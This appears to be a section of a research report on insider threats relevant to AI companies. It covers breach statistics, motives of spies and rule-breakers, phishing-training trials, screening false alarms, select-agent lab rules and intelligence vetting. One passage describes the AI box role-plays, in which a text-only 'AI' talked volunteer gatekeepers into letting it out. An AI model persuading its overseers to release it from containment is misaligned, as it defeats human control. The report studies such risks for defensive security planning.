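Verizon counts employees, contractors and interns as internal actors. They played a part in 12% of breaches, down from 18% a year earlier, mostly through error or misuse. Error covers anything done, or left undone, "incorrectly or inadvertently". Misuse means using entrusted access for a purpose, or in a way, that the organisation did not intend. Errors caused 1,750 breaches, about 8% of the total, and misuse caused 766, about 3%.

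Most of the errors are mundane, such as sending data to the wrong recipient, putting a database online without access controls, or losing things. Of these breaches, 98% involved personal data. Anthropic's open database of draft web pages was the same kind of mistake. Verizon reports that security researchers find most of the exposed databases, but it doesn't know how often someone with worse intentions has already copied them.

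In Verizon's data, convenience was a motive in 60% of misuse breaches, money in 33%, espionage and grudges in 4% each, and fun in 2%. Verizon's example of convenience is an employee who emails company files to a personal account to keep working at home. The percentages are uncertain because Verizon leaves out records where the answer is unknown, and it knew the offender's job in only 89 of the 766 cases. Still, they suggest that people who break rules to get their work done greatly outnumber those who do it out of curiosity.

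Conviction isn't on the list, unless it is counted under "other", which makes up 2%. That may not mean much for AI companies, because plenty of AI researchers have strong opinions about who should have a model, whereas few people have them about who should see a customer database.

The 12% figure also leaves out most people who fall for a trick. If an employee types a password into a fake login page, Verizon treats the attacker as the actor and the employee as the target. For containment, though, the employee may count as a careless insider. Verizon separately reports that 62% of breaches involved any unintentional human contribution. Careless staff therefore contributed to between 8% and 62% of breaches, depending on whether being deceived counts as carelessness.

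Neither number means that technical defences are otherwise sound. Leaving aside error and misuse, software flaws were the most common way in, at 31%, compared with 13% for stolen or abused credentials. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be exploited, and the median time to a complete fix was 43 days. Slow patching is partly a human failing, but Verizon mainly blames the number of flaws, and even in the best years 60% to 70% of them were still unfixed after a week. In ordinary businesses, people are one weak point among several. AI companies may patch faster, but no comparable count exists for them.

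### How selection changes the picture

Errors account for a falling share of breaches, but this doesn't show that staff are getting more careful, because the number of error breaches rose in 2026. Errors made up 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, according to Verizon's executive summary. The 2025 edition included roughly 1,500 error breaches (12% of about 12,200), fewer than the 2026 edition. Verizon had started collecting data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, which added thousands of breaches by outsiders to the total.

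Writers also still cite old percentages. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a forum post, cites the 2022 edition for its claim that insiders cause more than 25% of breaches. The latest figure is less than half that, but the drop does not mean that insiders have become half as dangerous.

In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains that a breach enters the data only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, and a usable record reaches a contributor. The data omit blocked attempts and undetected thefts, so the 12% figure is not a company's chance of an insider breach.

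These filters probably favour mistakes over deliberate misuse. Many laws require organisations to disclose leaks of personal data, and customers who find their records online will complain. An insider who copies a secret file is using authorised access, so there may be nothing to notice. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* adds that companies often keep insider cases quiet to protect their reputations. Verizon attributes part of the recent fall in misuse to changes in who contributes data and what they can detect. But many small errors must also go unnoticed, so nobody can calculate the true ratio of mistakes to misuse.

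Monitoring software picks up rule-breaking that never becomes a breach. Uploading company data to unapproved AI services is now the third most common non-malicious violation in Verizon's monitoring data, and its share has quadrupled since the previous year. Source code was uploaded most often, and 3.2% of violations involved research or technical documents. Two thirds of people who used AI services on work computers did so through non-corporate accounts. Verizon's press release gives 45% as the figure for unapproved AI use, but in the report that figure covers all regular users, authorised or not. Staff at an AI company have less reason to upload data to outside services because they have good models in-house, though a researcher who prefers a competitor's model might do so.

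### Insiders who meant harm

Carnegie Mellon University's CERT division, a cybersecurity research centre, has collected well over a thousand insider cases, mostly of fraud, sabotage and theft. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), one of its early studies, conducted with the US Secret Service, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage. About 85% of the saboteurs had a grievance beforehand, and almost as many wanted revenge.

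Anger is unsurprising in saboteurs. To use it as a warning sign, a company would need to know how many angry employees never sabotage anything, and a collection of sabotage cases leaves those employees out. CERT's cases also come largely from investigators, court records and the press, so they favour conduct that a prosecutor could prove. An administrator who leaves a server open because of tiredness seldom ends up in court. This explains much of the difference between CERT's files, which are full of malicious acts, and Verizon's, where mistakes are common.

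CERT's more useful finding is that many people who stole intellectual property took some of it in the last month or so before they left. Verizon's data support this, since reviewing the recent activity of departing staff who had sensitive access has caught many breaches that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

The fullest public study of spies is *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, by Herbig (2017), for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. It covers 209 Americans, most of whom had been convicted of espionage or a related offence. The others include people with clear evidence against them who defected, died or received immunity before a trial. The researchers used news reports, books and other open sources, and coded up to three motives for each person.

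| Only or main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Thrills | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Recognition or ego | 0% | 1% | 1% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or a cause ahead of the United States. It had become almost as common a motive as money among people who began spying after 1990. Of that group, 68% were never paid, so an agency that looked only for debts and sudden wealth would have missed many of them. However, part of the change comes from the study's definitions, because the later group includes more people charged with offenses other than classic espionage, such as breaking export controls. Herbig also warns that coding motives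 is subjective and that caught spies tend to describe their intentions generously.

Only seven of the 209 were prosecuted for leaks, and they come closest to being contrarian insiders. One of them, Shamai Leibowitz, was a contract Hebrew translator for the FBI. In 2009 he gave a blogger about 200 pages of transcripts from wiretaps at the Israeli embassy, partly because he feared that Israel would attack Iran. He later told the judge that he had let "idealism and misguided patriotism" get ahead of him.

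The study counts only seven leakers in almost seventy years, but most leakers never face charges. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department. It opened 26 cases and identified 14 suspects, but no one was indicted. Adding those 14 suspects would have tripled the study's count. Edward Snowden isn't counted either, because he has never stood trial. The share of contrarians among known offenders therefore depends heavily on whom a government decides to prosecute.

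### Why staff say they break rules

Surveys can reach rule-breakers who were never caught. For *Why Employees Violate Cybersecurity Policies* (2022), Posey and Shoss asked more than 330 remote workers in various industries to report their stress and their compliance with security rules over ten working days. Two thirds broke a rule at least once, and on average, workers failed to comply in about one task in 20. When they broke rules knowingly, they did so 85% of the time to do their job better, get something they needed, or help a colleague, and they admitted wanting to cause harm in only 3% of cases.

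Proofpoint, which sells security training, found similar reasons in a much larger survey of 7,500 working adults in 15 countries, published as the *2024 State of the Phish*. Of those surveyed, 71% had done something risky, such as reusing a password, and 96% of that group had known it was risky. Their most common reasons were convenience (44%), saving time (39%) and urgency (24%). Proofpoint benefits from making the problem look big, and it counts some fairly minor lapses as risky, but Posey and Shoss reached much the same conclusion without having a product to sell.

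Both surveys rely on self-reports, and someone who steals from an employer is unlikely to admit it in a questionnaire, so the 3% for malice is probably too low. The figures for convenience are easier to believe because people have little reason to invent a lapse, and because Verizon also found convenience to be the most common motive in breaches that were investigated rather than self-reported.

Posey and Shoss also found that people were more likely to break rules knowingly on days when they felt more stressed. The study compared the same people on different days, so the result can't be explained by some people being both anxious and careless. A busy day could still cause the stress and the rule-breaking separately. Whether stress or busyness is the cause hardly matters for an AI company, since a launch deadline makes people both busier and more stressed.

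For the CERT study *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore, Perl and colleagues surveyed specialists who run insider-threat programmes about their own organisations. One measure was perceived organisational support, which is how far employees believe their employer values their work and cares about their wellbeing. Organisations with more of it reported fewer deliberate insider incidents.

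Supportive management may prevent sabotage, but CERT had too few organisations to separate that explanation from others. An organisation that has just suffered a theft often brings in searches and monitoring, which make employees feel less supported, so the incidents could be causing the low scores. Mass layoffs could cause both the incidents and the low scores. The same specialist also supplied both answers, and someone who thinks badly of their employer may remember more incidents. To separate these explanations, an employer would have to change how it manages some randomly chosen departments and compare them with the rest over several years. Deliberate incidents are so rare that even a large company might see too few to tell.

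### Phishing tests and dropped USB drives

Experimenters have randomised training against phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or installing malicious software. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. For eight months, the employer sent each employee roughly one simulated phishing email a month. Employees were randomly assigned to five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked a bad link immediately saw training material, either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, which was either general or tailored to the email that had fooled them. In the control group, they saw only an error page.

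Training lowered the average failure rate by about two percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, since some emails fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others more than 30%. Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently employees had taken a separate, mandatory annual security course and whether they clicked.

One reason for the poor result is that people barely looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click next time, though people who finish may be more careful anyway. Those who finished the static pages did worse afterwards.

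More than 56% of employees clicked at least once. If everyone had the same 10% chance of failing each of eight emails, about 57% would fail at least once, so the result is roughly what one would expect if almost anyone can be fooled occasionally. The comparison is rough because the emails varied widely in difficulty, but the result fits badly with the idea that a company could solve the problem by finding a careless few. Verizon's contributors, however, report that policy violations cluster in a small group of "troublemakers", so whether a few people cause most lapses may depend on the type of lapse. Uploading files to a personal account every week is a habit, whereas a well-made phishing email can fool people who have no such habit.

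In a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that employees who got training after clicking on a phishing email became more likely to fall for later ones. A follow-up by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), linked falling for phishing more to inattention than to lack of knowledge. If that is right, lessons on spotting fake emails do so little because most people who click could have spotted the fake if they had been looking for one.

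Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found the same pattern at an American financial technology firm. They randomly assigned 12,511 employees to lectures, lectures plus exercises, or no training, and then sent each of them one fake email. Neither kind of training had a significant effect. The click rate was 7% for emails that were easy to spot as fake and 15% for hard ones. However, the untrained group had only 462 people, because the firm needed to train almost everyone for legal reasons. A group that small has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

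Earlier research was more encouraging. People often scored better on quizzes after training, and in some workplaces they clicked on fewer test phishing emails from one round to the next. Ho and colleagues point out that several of these workplace studies had no untrained group, so clicks may have fallen only because the later emails were less convincing. A study of 7,089 Korean organisations linked more time on training to fewer incidents, but an organisation that pays for more training probably pays for better defences too. In Dawkins and Haney's *Beyond the Click* (2026), three specialists still describe a heated debate about training, though they also discuss why so many programmes fail to change behaviour.

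Even a real benefit of two points would help little against an attacker who emails hundreds of employees and needs only one victim. Employee reporting looks more promising. Rozema and Davis found that in 36% to 55% of the cases they compared, an employee reported the fake email before anyone in the group clicked on it. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports let a large company detect new phishing campaigns quickly without overloading its security staff.

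An older experiment, *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016), tested a different kind of carelessness. Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues left 297 USB drives around the University of Illinois campus, with files that contacted the researchers when someone opened them on an internet-connected computer. People picked up 98% of the drives and opened files on at least 45%, the first within six minutes. The share of drives that people plugged in is between those figures.

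Labelling a drive "confidential" didn't make people significantly more likely to open it. About two thirds of those who answered a survey afterwards said they wanted to return the drive, and 18% said they were curious. But nearly half looked at tempting files such as holiday photos before looking for the owner's details. They were not technically incompetent, and an AI engineer might well do the same with a drive found in the office car park. A company can largely remove this risk by blocking unknown drives on its computers, whatever its employees have learned about them.

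### The AI box role-plays

Discussions of whether people could contain a powerful AI sometimes cite a series of informal games that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, began in 2002. He played an AI that could communicate only by text, while another person played a gatekeeper who was supposed to keep it confined. By his account, he persuaded three of five gatekeepers to let him out.

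The games prove little because there were only five, the gatekeepers volunteered, and they risked nothing worse than losing some money. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check whether his arguments would have worked on an engineer who was guarding a real model and could lose their job. Some people who were confident they would refuse gave in, but the games can't be used to estimate how often a company's own staff would.

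### The false-alarm problem

If training can't make everyone reliable, a company might try to identify the few people who are dangerous. A 2003 report by the US National Research Council, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, shows why this is hard. Some agencies screen staff with polygraphs, so the council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed a fairly accurate test and calculated the results at two thresholds for failing someone.

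| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to spare most innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the first setting, only one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. At the second, it's one in about 20, but most of the spies pass and keep their jobs. Both rows use the same test. The trouble arises because spies are rare, so even a small error rate among the 9,990 innocent people means that a large number of them fail.

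If b is the share of employees who are spies, s the share of spies who fail the test and f the share of innocent employees who fail it, the chance that someone who fails is a spy is sb ÷ (sb + f(1 − b)). With the first threshold, s is 0.8 and f is 0.16, so if one employee in a thousand is a spy (b = 0.001), the chance is about 0.5%. If one in ten were a spy, it would be about 36%. With one in a thousand, f would have to fall from 16% to about 0.08% for half of those who failed to be spies.

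The same calculation applies to any test for a rare kind of person, including a personality questionnaire or software that scores employees on their behaviour. Suppose an AI company has 2,000 staff, two of whom would leak a model's weights if they got the chance. A test as good as the council's, at the stricter setting, would flag about 320 innocent people. At the laxer setting, it would flag about eight and have a 64% chance of missing both leakers. Real tests are likely to be worse. The council concluded that polygraphs are almost certainly less accurate for general screening than for questions about a specific incident. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* suggests screening for "dark personality traits" but later acknowledges that people can hide them.

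If a second test made independent errors, only about 256 of the 1,598 innocent people who failed the first test would fail both. The real number would be higher, since someone who fails because interrogations make them nervous will probably be nervous again.

Verizon reports that about one in 500 employees, across almost 270,000 work computers, had opened extremist, violent or exploitative material that could expose them to blackmail. At that rate, a company of 10,000 would have about 20 such employees, few enough to investigate. But nobody has shown how many of them give in to blackmail.

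The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged. Suspending 320 engineers would cripple the company, but a small team might be able to check their recent downloads in a few weeks. The council also accepted that polygraphs might deter some spies and prompt confessions, benefits that its table leaves out. None of these benefits requires the company to treat a failed test as evidence of guilt.

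### Frequent mistakes and rare thefts

Breach counts, surveys and experiments all show that well-meaning people often break or weaken controls, and the experiments also show that the usual training barely changes this. The evidence is mixed on which insiders a company should worry about most. Mistakes look like the main problem in Verizon's figures, whereas CERT and PERSEREC study people who did serious harm on purpose.

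A rough calculation shows how much this depends on severity. If Verizon's breakdown of motives held for all 766 misuse breaches, about 250 would be for financial gain, compared with 1,750 errors, a ratio of one to seven. Thefts would then do more damage in total if the average theft cost more than seven times as much as the average error. That seems quite likely when the error is a letter sent to the wrong patient and the theft is of a company's main trade secret. Verizon's count doesn't show which does more damage, because it counts every breach equally, whatever the loss.

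For an AI company, carelessness can do as much damage as malice. An engineer who publishes a model's weights by mistake does as much harm as a thief who posts them. The open connection in Irregular's tests was an ordinary error, like those in Verizon's data.

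## Biosecurity laboratories: their incidents and their personnel rules

Biologists who study dangerous pathogens work under some of the same conditions as AI researchers. Many are at universities, where people expect to share results and materials. Pathogens are easy to copy, because a few bacteria can grow into a large stock, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread. For more than twenty years, the United States has restricted who may handle the most dangerous pathogens, so its laboratories have a much longer record of insider incidents, and of rules meant to prevent them, than AI companies do.

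### Deliberate acts and accidents

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. About 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated postal centre stayed shut until March 2005.

The FBI investigated the 2001 anthrax letters for seven years. An early suspect was Steven Hatfill, who had worked at USAMRIID, the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He had once had access to the strain used in the letters, and in 2001 he filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic used against anthrax, though he had an infection that could explain them. By 2007, genetic tests had led investigators to a particular flask of spores, to which Hatfill had never had access. The government later paid him a settlement worth millions of dollars.

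Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at USAMRIID, was responsible for the flask. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) adds that he kept suspicious hours in the laboratory just before each mailing, had the skill to make the powder, and feared that his life's work was about to fail. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested the case.

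The scientific evidence was weaker than the FBI had suggested. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that a committee of scientists agreed the FBI had identified the right strain but found that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The mailed spores were genetically similar to those in the flask, but somebody must have grown at least one more batch between the flask and the letters. The Washington Times (2011) quoted the committee's finding that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusion "but not as definitive as stated".

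ProPublica described the rest of the case as largely circumstantial and reported that the FBI had ruled out as many as 419 other people who could have had access to the flask or to spores Ivins had shared. The case therefore depends partly on the FBI having been right to rule out all of them. If it was, Ivins was a malicious insider who had worked at the laboratory for two decades.

The best-known accident happened in June 2014 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Staff in a high-containment laboratory treated anthrax samples with a chemical that was supposed to kill the bacteria. After seeing no growth for a day, they sent the samples to laboratories with less protection. About a week later, a colleague noticed bacteria growing on a plate from the same work. Dozens of employees might have been exposed, though none fell ill. After its own inquiry,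 the CDC mainly blamed the lack of an approved written plan. As in the tests that Irregular built for Anthropic, people relied on a safety assumption that nobody had properly checked.

A 2025 incident at another Fort Detrick laboratory, the Integrated Research Facility, was deliberate. The facility belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and studies diseases such as Ebola. An anonymous official told Fox News that one researcher had poked holes in another's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said a contractor was acting on a "personal dispute", according to The Blaze's *Vindictive researcher at high-security NIH lab risked deadly outbreak over petty dispute*. He said the incident happened in early March and that he did not hear of it until later. The government stopped research at the facility in late April. Baltimore Fishbowl reported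 that officials in the surrounding county said nobody in the federal government had told them about a problem.

If these accounts are right, the contractor was a malicious insider, but his or her target was a colleague. The stand-down appears to have halted the laboratory's work for months, according to a press release from Maryland lawmakers published by Capitol Releases. In a March 2026 letter released by Senator Van Hollen's office (2026), the lawmakers were still asking about the facility's future.

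### What the yearly counts include

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the laboratories that hold these agents and collects reports of thefts, losses and releases. A release means that an agent escaped the first layer of containment or that someone was exposed to it at work. In 2024, apparently the latest year with a published count, the program received reports of no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases, none of which made anyone ill.

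Most releases had little to do with the people the programme had approved. Laboratories outside the programme reported 190 of the releases. These are mainly hospital laboratories and the like, which may identify a select agent in a patient's sample only after someone has handled it on an open bench. Their staff made up 876 of the 945 people who received medical follow-up. These staff hardly count as careless insiders, since they did not know what they were handling.

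Registered laboratories reported the other 83 releases, or about one a year for every 107 of the 8,902 people approved to work with select agents. At that rate, a group of 200 would have about an 85% chance of at least one release in a year. This estimate is based on real data, unlike the invented figures used earlier for the chance that someone breaks a control. It is rough, though, because some releases come from failed equipment or animal bites, and about half of the 83 appear to have carried little or no risk of exposure.

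An official breakdown from an earlier year, published by the advocacy group Judicial Watch, lists the causes of 193 releases. In 138 of them, someone had handled an agent outside the safety cabinet or other containment equipment. The rest were mostly needle sticks, spills, mechanical faults and failures of protective clothing.

Eight of the nine losses in 2024 were record-keeping problems, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory, and the laboratory found the missing material in the ninth case. The absence of reported thefts offers only limited reassurance. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, points out in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) that most select agents are living organisms that people can grow from a tiny starting sample, which makes accurate inventories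 difficult. A thief could take a trace of a culture and leave every vial in place, much as someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original.

The figures also depend on laboratories reporting their own incidents. Texas A&M University failed to report that a researcher had in 2006 caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, and regulators learned of it only the following year.

### How the American rules work

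Before the 2001 anthrax letters, federal rules mainly covered the shipping of select agents. Congress then extended the rules to anyone who holds or uses these agents.

A laboratory must now register before working with regulated biological agents. It submits a list of the agents, the rooms, the people who will have access and the work they will do, and inspectors visit before it receives a certificate. It then needs permission to transfer an agent to another laboratory and approval for certain experiments, such as giving a pathogen resistance to a drug that doctors or vets rely on.

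Everyone who will have access must pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Approval lasts three years. The legal grounds for refusal include a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use, unlawful presence in the country and past commitment to a mental institution. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, and the FBI identified 18 people who had to be refused, about 0.4% of the total. The FBI also gets automatic notice when an approved person is arrested, and by 2009 it had begun rechecking names about every six months. These checks cannot detect carelessness, or a researcher with a clean record who becomes angry years later.

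Since 2012, stricter rules have covered Tier 1 agents, the ones with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, such as anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Just over half of the 230 registered organisations have approval to hold at least one. Employers must assess each person's suitability before giving them access and keep monitoring it afterwards. They must also have a procedure for staff to report anything about themselves or a colleague that could make the work unsafe, and train staff to use it. Employers decide most of the details, including how thoroughly to check someone's past.

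Inspectors, who can arrive unannounced, made 196 visits in 2024. They can put a laboratory on a corrective plan, suspend or cancel its registration, or refer it to investigators who can seek a fine. That year they suspended or cancelled no registrations and referred one laboratory to investigators over its inventory and records. The programme concludes that most laboratories comply, though lenient inspectors would produce similar figures.

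The Defense Department and other agencies have added stricter programmes of their own, as *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* notes. The military's biological personnel reliability programme is modelled on older ones for nuclear and chemical weapons. A certifying official decides whether each person is fit for the work and can suspend them from it.

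| Measure | All select agents | Tier 1 agents | Military reliability programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI records check | Required | Required | Required |
| Suitability assessment before access | Employer's choice | Required | Required, with a certifying official's approval |
| Continuing review | FBI rechecks | FBI rechecks and monitoring by the employer | Supervisors' monitoring and periodic reassessment |
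| Reports by colleagues | Employer's choice | Required procedure | Required |
| Medical checks and drug tests | Employer's choice | Employer's choice | Usual |

A reliability programme mainly targets unfit or untrustworthy people and does much less about bad procedures. In 2015 the US military admitted that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade while its staff believed they had killed it. The site came under the Army's reliability rules, but its staff could all have passed every check, because the fault lay in the method of killing the spores and in the test for survivors.

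### The 2009 advice against a national programme

After Ivins's death, the government asked NSABB whether everyone with access to select agents should have to join a formal reliability programme. In May 2009, NSABB advised against this requirement, but it wanted stronger FBI checks and left each institution free to set up its own programme.

NSABB's main reason was that nobody had shown that the extra tests would identify dangerous people. It listed desirable traits, including emotional stability, sound judgement and freedom from vulnerability to coercion, and looked for ways to measure them. Psychological tests could often detect major mental illness but were much worse at detecting subtler problems, and identifying malicious intent seemed extremely difficult or impossible. Credit checks were "essentially meaningless" for a workforce that ranged from indebted students to tenured professors.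 Medical examinations helped to keep staff safe, but there was no evidence that they would stop a malicious insider. Even when a test produced a result, there was no objective standard for using it to judge someone's reliability.

NSABB also worried that a burdensome reliability programme might drive talented young scientists to other subjects and push work on select agents out of universities or out of the country. The United States would then be slower to develop vaccines and treatments, which could harm public health more than insiders did. NSABB added that reliability measures might isolate select agent researchers from other scientists, and that isolation could make an insider more dangerous. Most select agents also occur in nature, so even perfect laboratory security would leave other ways of getting them.

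Some of NSABB's arguments are weaker. Fewer than 1% of applicants failed the FBI check, which NSABB took as evidence that institutions were already screening people well. But the check looks only for things like convictions and immigration problems, so few people would fail it whether or not institutions screened well. NSABB also recommended engaged leaders and close-knit teams, because the people it consulted kept naming them as the best defence. That evidence is only opinion, and NSABB had declined to rely on psychological tests because they had no better support. Several NSABB members ran laboratories or research institutes that a national programme would have burdened.

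NSABB had not been briefed on what the anthrax investigation had found about staff screening. Those details came out in 2011, when a panel of psychiatrists and other experts reported on Ivins's medical records. CBS News' *Panel* summarizes the experts' main findings. Ivins had a long psychiatric history before the Army laboratory hired him in 1980, and the panel thought that history would have disqualified him from a security clearance. He left it off his annual medical forms. He named a psychiatrist on his disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records, although he had signed waivers that allowed it. Near the end of his career, colleagues saw signs that he was deteriorating, including a black eye from a drunken fall, and did not report them.

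This supports peer reporting and following up on information a company already has. It supports psychological screening less strongly because a study of one accused man, like CERT's sabotage cases, leaves out the harmless people with similar histories. No member believed that a "bioterrorist profile" exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). If people can lose their jobs over a psychiatric history, they also have a reason to avoid treatment or, as Ivins did, to conceal their history.

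In its advice on peer reporting, NSABB expected most worrying behaviour to be temporary and to have an ordinary cause, such as a divorce or a death in the family. It therefore wanted staff to be able to step back temporarily from dangerous work without penalty, and wanted confidentiality for both the person reporting and the person reported. It also noted that students may be afraid to report a senior scientist, so they need to know whom else to tell.

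The government later followed part of the advice. NSABB had asked it to shorten the list of select agents or divide it by risk, and the 2012 rules divided it by creating Tier 1. But they also made suitability assessments and peer reporting compulsory for that tier, which was a compromise between NSABB's position and a full reliability programme.

### Two people in the laboratory

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have a biosafety level. Level 4 (BSL-4), the highest, is for agents such as Ebola, and researchers usually handle anthrax at level 3. After the FBI named Ivins, some people proposed a two-person rule, under which nobody could be alone in these laboratories.

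Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, told Katsnelson in *How to fix biosecurity?* (2008) that the anthrax mailings would in all likelihood not have happened if Ivins's laboratory had had a two-person rule and video cameras in its workspaces. He was more worried about the roughly 400 level 3 laboratories than about the few at level 4. He said the federal rules then required only one specific physical security measure, a lock on the door. One research institute had already adopted a two-person rule, cameras and round-the-clock guards after it accidentally sent live anthrax to a children's hospital's research centre in 2004.

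A two-person rule would have made the anthrax mailings harder to carry out, but Ebright's confidence that it would have prevented them goes beyond the evidence. Investigators held Ivins's solitary night work against him, which shows why the rule appealed. But growing anthrax was part of his job, so a colleague at the next bench might have watched him do it and noticed nothing wrong. A patient culprit could also have spread the work over ordinary days.

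The directors of all the major American BSL-4 laboratories opposed the two-person security rule. LeDuc, Anderson and colleagues (2009), in *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule*, explain that two or more people are usually at work there anyway. In the evenings, at weekends and when one person's task runs late, however, the rule would require somebody to put on a protective suit just to watch. A bored observer waiting to go home adds distraction and time pressure, which make mistakes more likely, and an accident could expose the observer too. LeDuc and colleagues did want a second person present for physically risky jobs, such as handling monkeys, climbing ladders and training newcomers.

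They preferred cameras and freezers that record who opens them, which leave a lasting record without putting an extra person in danger. European specialists broadly agreed about the two-person rule and wanted each laboratory to decide task by task. But Ippolito, Nisii and colleagues (2009), in *European Perspective of 2-Person Rule for Biosafety Level 4 Laboratories*, were less impressed by cameras, which can deter theft but do little to ensure that people handle pathogens properly, since a recording of someone filling a tube does not show what is in it.

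At NSABB's public meeting, people from institutions that had tried some form of the rule called it very resource-intensive, and others thought small laboratories would struggle to staff it. The critics had an interest in avoiding the expense, but the supporters had no trial or comparison either. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* criticizes authorities for not always basing such rules on documented evidence of effectiveness.

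Ebright was worried about a lone culprit and the directors mainly about tired people making mistakes, so they were partly arguing about different dangers. If accidents are far more common than deliberate acts, a rule that slightly increases accidents could do more harm than good, unless the rare deliberate act is bad enough to outweigh them. A laboratory could avoid much of this conflict by requiring a second person only when someone takes agents out of storage or out of the building.

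### Whether the rules prevent incidents

The Federal Select Agent Program has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers, and no illnesses among the public, from work in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. This is a good safety record, but it is much weaker evidence that the personnel rules stop deliberate attacks, because such attacks were already very rare. If an insider would have attacked the public about once every 30 years without the rules, the chance of seeing no attacks in the 22 years to 2024 would still be almost even.

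The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had passed personnel screening. The benefits of personnel rules are harder to measure, since nobody can count the people who never applied because they expected to fail screening, or who got help after a colleague reported a concern. A fair test would compare similar laboratories with and without a given measure and count near misses, since thefts and attacks are too rare to show a difference.

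Recent changes will make the trend harder to interpret. A new list of select agents, in effect since 16 January 2025, dropped three species of *Brucella* bacteria, which had been the agents laboratories most often registered with the CDC. Hospital laboratories often find *Brucella* in patients' samples, so reported releases may fall even if no one works more carefully. In May 2025 an executive order restricted federal funding for experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, but it has little to do with who is fit to do the research.

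The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) analyzed how quickly it sent laboratories their inspection reports in 2025, when government funding lapsed for 43 days. Prompt reports let laboratories fix problems sooner, but reporting speed measures the inspectors' work, not whether anyone in a laboratory behaved differently as a result.

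## Intelligence agencies and nuclear forces: vetting, monitoring and their failures

Researchers who work with dangerous pathogens pass a records check and, for the most dangerous ones, a review by their employer. American intelligence agencies and nuclear forces investigate people much more deeply before trusting them and keep checking them until they leave. Even so, several people who passed these checks have given away enormous quantities of secrets, and at least two of them said they did so because they thought it was right.

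### From application to departure

The regime is a sequence of steps, and the later ones exist partly because the earlier ones can fail.

| Step | What happens | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | Investigators check criminal, financial and employment records and interview the applicant and people who know them | Lies, crimes, debts, foreign ties |
| Clearance | An official weighs the results and grants eligibility up to a level such as Secret or Top Secret | People whose history suggests they are unreliable or open to pressure |
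| Need-to-know and compartmentation | Cleared staff see only what their work requires, and the most sensitive programmes keep their own access lists | Nobody in particular; it limits what any one person can give away |
| Polygraph, at some agencies | An examiner asks about spying, leaks and sometimes private conduct | Hidden contacts and past breaches |
| Continuous vetting | Automated checks search criminal, financial and other records | Trouble that starts after hiring |
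| Monitoring of computer use | Software logs searches, downloads and printing | Unusual browsing or copying |
| Exit | The agency cancels accounts and badges and reminds the leaver of a lifelong duty of secrecy | Last-minute theft and forgotten accounts |

The polygraph is the most doubtful step in vetting, because the National Research Council found it too inaccurate to rely on for security screening. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed the polygraph while spying for Moscow.

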